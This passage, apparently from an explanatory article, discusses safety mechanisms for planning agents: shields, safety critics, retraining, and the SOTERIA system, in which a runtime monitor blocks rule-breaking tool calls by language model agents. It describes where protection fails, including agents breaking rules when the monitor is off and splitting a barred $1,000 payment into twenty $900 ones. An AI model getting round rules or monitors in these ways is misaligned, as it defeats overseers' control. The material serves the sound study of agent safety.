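The first four need no retraining of the policy, although a safety critic or a new evaluator may need training of its own. A penalty on cost changes the reward. It makes costly branches less attractive, but a large enough reward can still outweigh it, whereas a cut branch stays excluded however high its reward is. A larger budget helps when the search has missed something that its model can simulate. Even a million cycles didn't help CC-MCP in the windy grid, because its model didn't include wind.

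A shield can also protect a policy that acts without search, since it needs only the proposed action and a model of the environment. A search tree helps more with choosing an alternative than with blocking the unsafe action. Suppose a driving policy assigns a 70% probability to taking a street past a school, 20% to turning round and 10% to a detour. If a shield blocks the street, the policy will probably turn round, and at the next junction it may try to return to the same street. A planner with that street removed from its tree would compare complete routes that avoid it.

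Tests with language model agents support this point. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has a model write a plan as a small program with branches for different results. A theorem prover then checks the plan against formal rules, such as a rule that before cancelling a reservation, the agent must confirm that none of the flights has been flown. During execution, a monitor blocks any tool call that would break a rule, and the agent consults the plan for another way forward. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent completed 88% of airline tasks without breaking a rule, compared with 56% for the best alternative, which checked actions but had no verified plan. However, the agent with a verified plan cost more than twice as much per task.

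Retraining can make a planner safer when added search does not. In *SafeBranch*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) retrained a model that controls a robot in simulated homes. After an unsafe run, they returned the simulator to the step that caused the problem, had the model propose a safer action with a critic's help, and trained it to prefer that action. The share of tasks it completed safely rose from 3.1% to 28.1%. When the model looked ahead before acting instead of being retrained, it completed no tasks safely, and its overall success fell from 65.6% to 21.9%. The retrained model still failed to complete most tasks safely, and because it runs without a critic, an auditor has no critic decisions to check.

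### Where the protection ends

Training corrects a critic's underestimates of cost more reliably than its overestimates. Parthasarathy and colleagues explain that if the critic underestimates a cost, the planner enters the branch in the training simulator, the cost appears, and the next version of the critic learns from it. If the critic overestimates a cost, the planner cuts the branch and collects no evidence that it was safe. A finished critic may therefore be too cautious without anyone noticing. Developers can check for this by running a sample of the cut branches in an accurate simulator.

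The critic's underestimates are corrected only for situations that come up in the simulator. In new situations, the search tends to find branches whose cost the critic underestimates, just as it finds overrated steps.

Only the critic accounts for harms beyond the end of the tree, and discounting shrinks them. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a harm scored as 1 adds only about 0.08 to the total if it happens 50 steps later. The critic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) predicts safety over a fixed number of steps, so it does not cover harms after that.

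Some harms are missing from the cost altogether. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes this fault from underestimating the cost, because better predictions can't fix a limit that omits the harm. A rule about single actions can also miss their combined effect. An agent barred from making payments above $1,000 could still make 20 payments of $900.

The same caution applies to SOTERIA's results. Its agents broke no rules in 207 tasks with any of four models, but those rules were the 24 to 41 formulas per benchmark that the monitor itself enforced. While checking the results, He and colleagues found that some rules were missing or wrongly written, and corrected them.

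Cutting a branch protects people only if the system's action comes from the tree or plan. He and colleagues tested this by switching the monitor off. With verified plans alone, agents broke rules 12 times in 50 airline tasks using GPT-5.4-mini and 22 times using Gemini 3 Flash, compared with zero when the monitor was on. Some plans had not passed every check, and without the monitor, agents could depart from those that had.

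A robot can execute a different action from the one its planner chose, even if nothing overrides the plan, because a motor may respond late or reach its limit. *Towards Safe World Models* notes that developers need logs of the actions and the resulting states to tell such a failure from a wrong prediction. A saved search tree contains only the action the planner chose.
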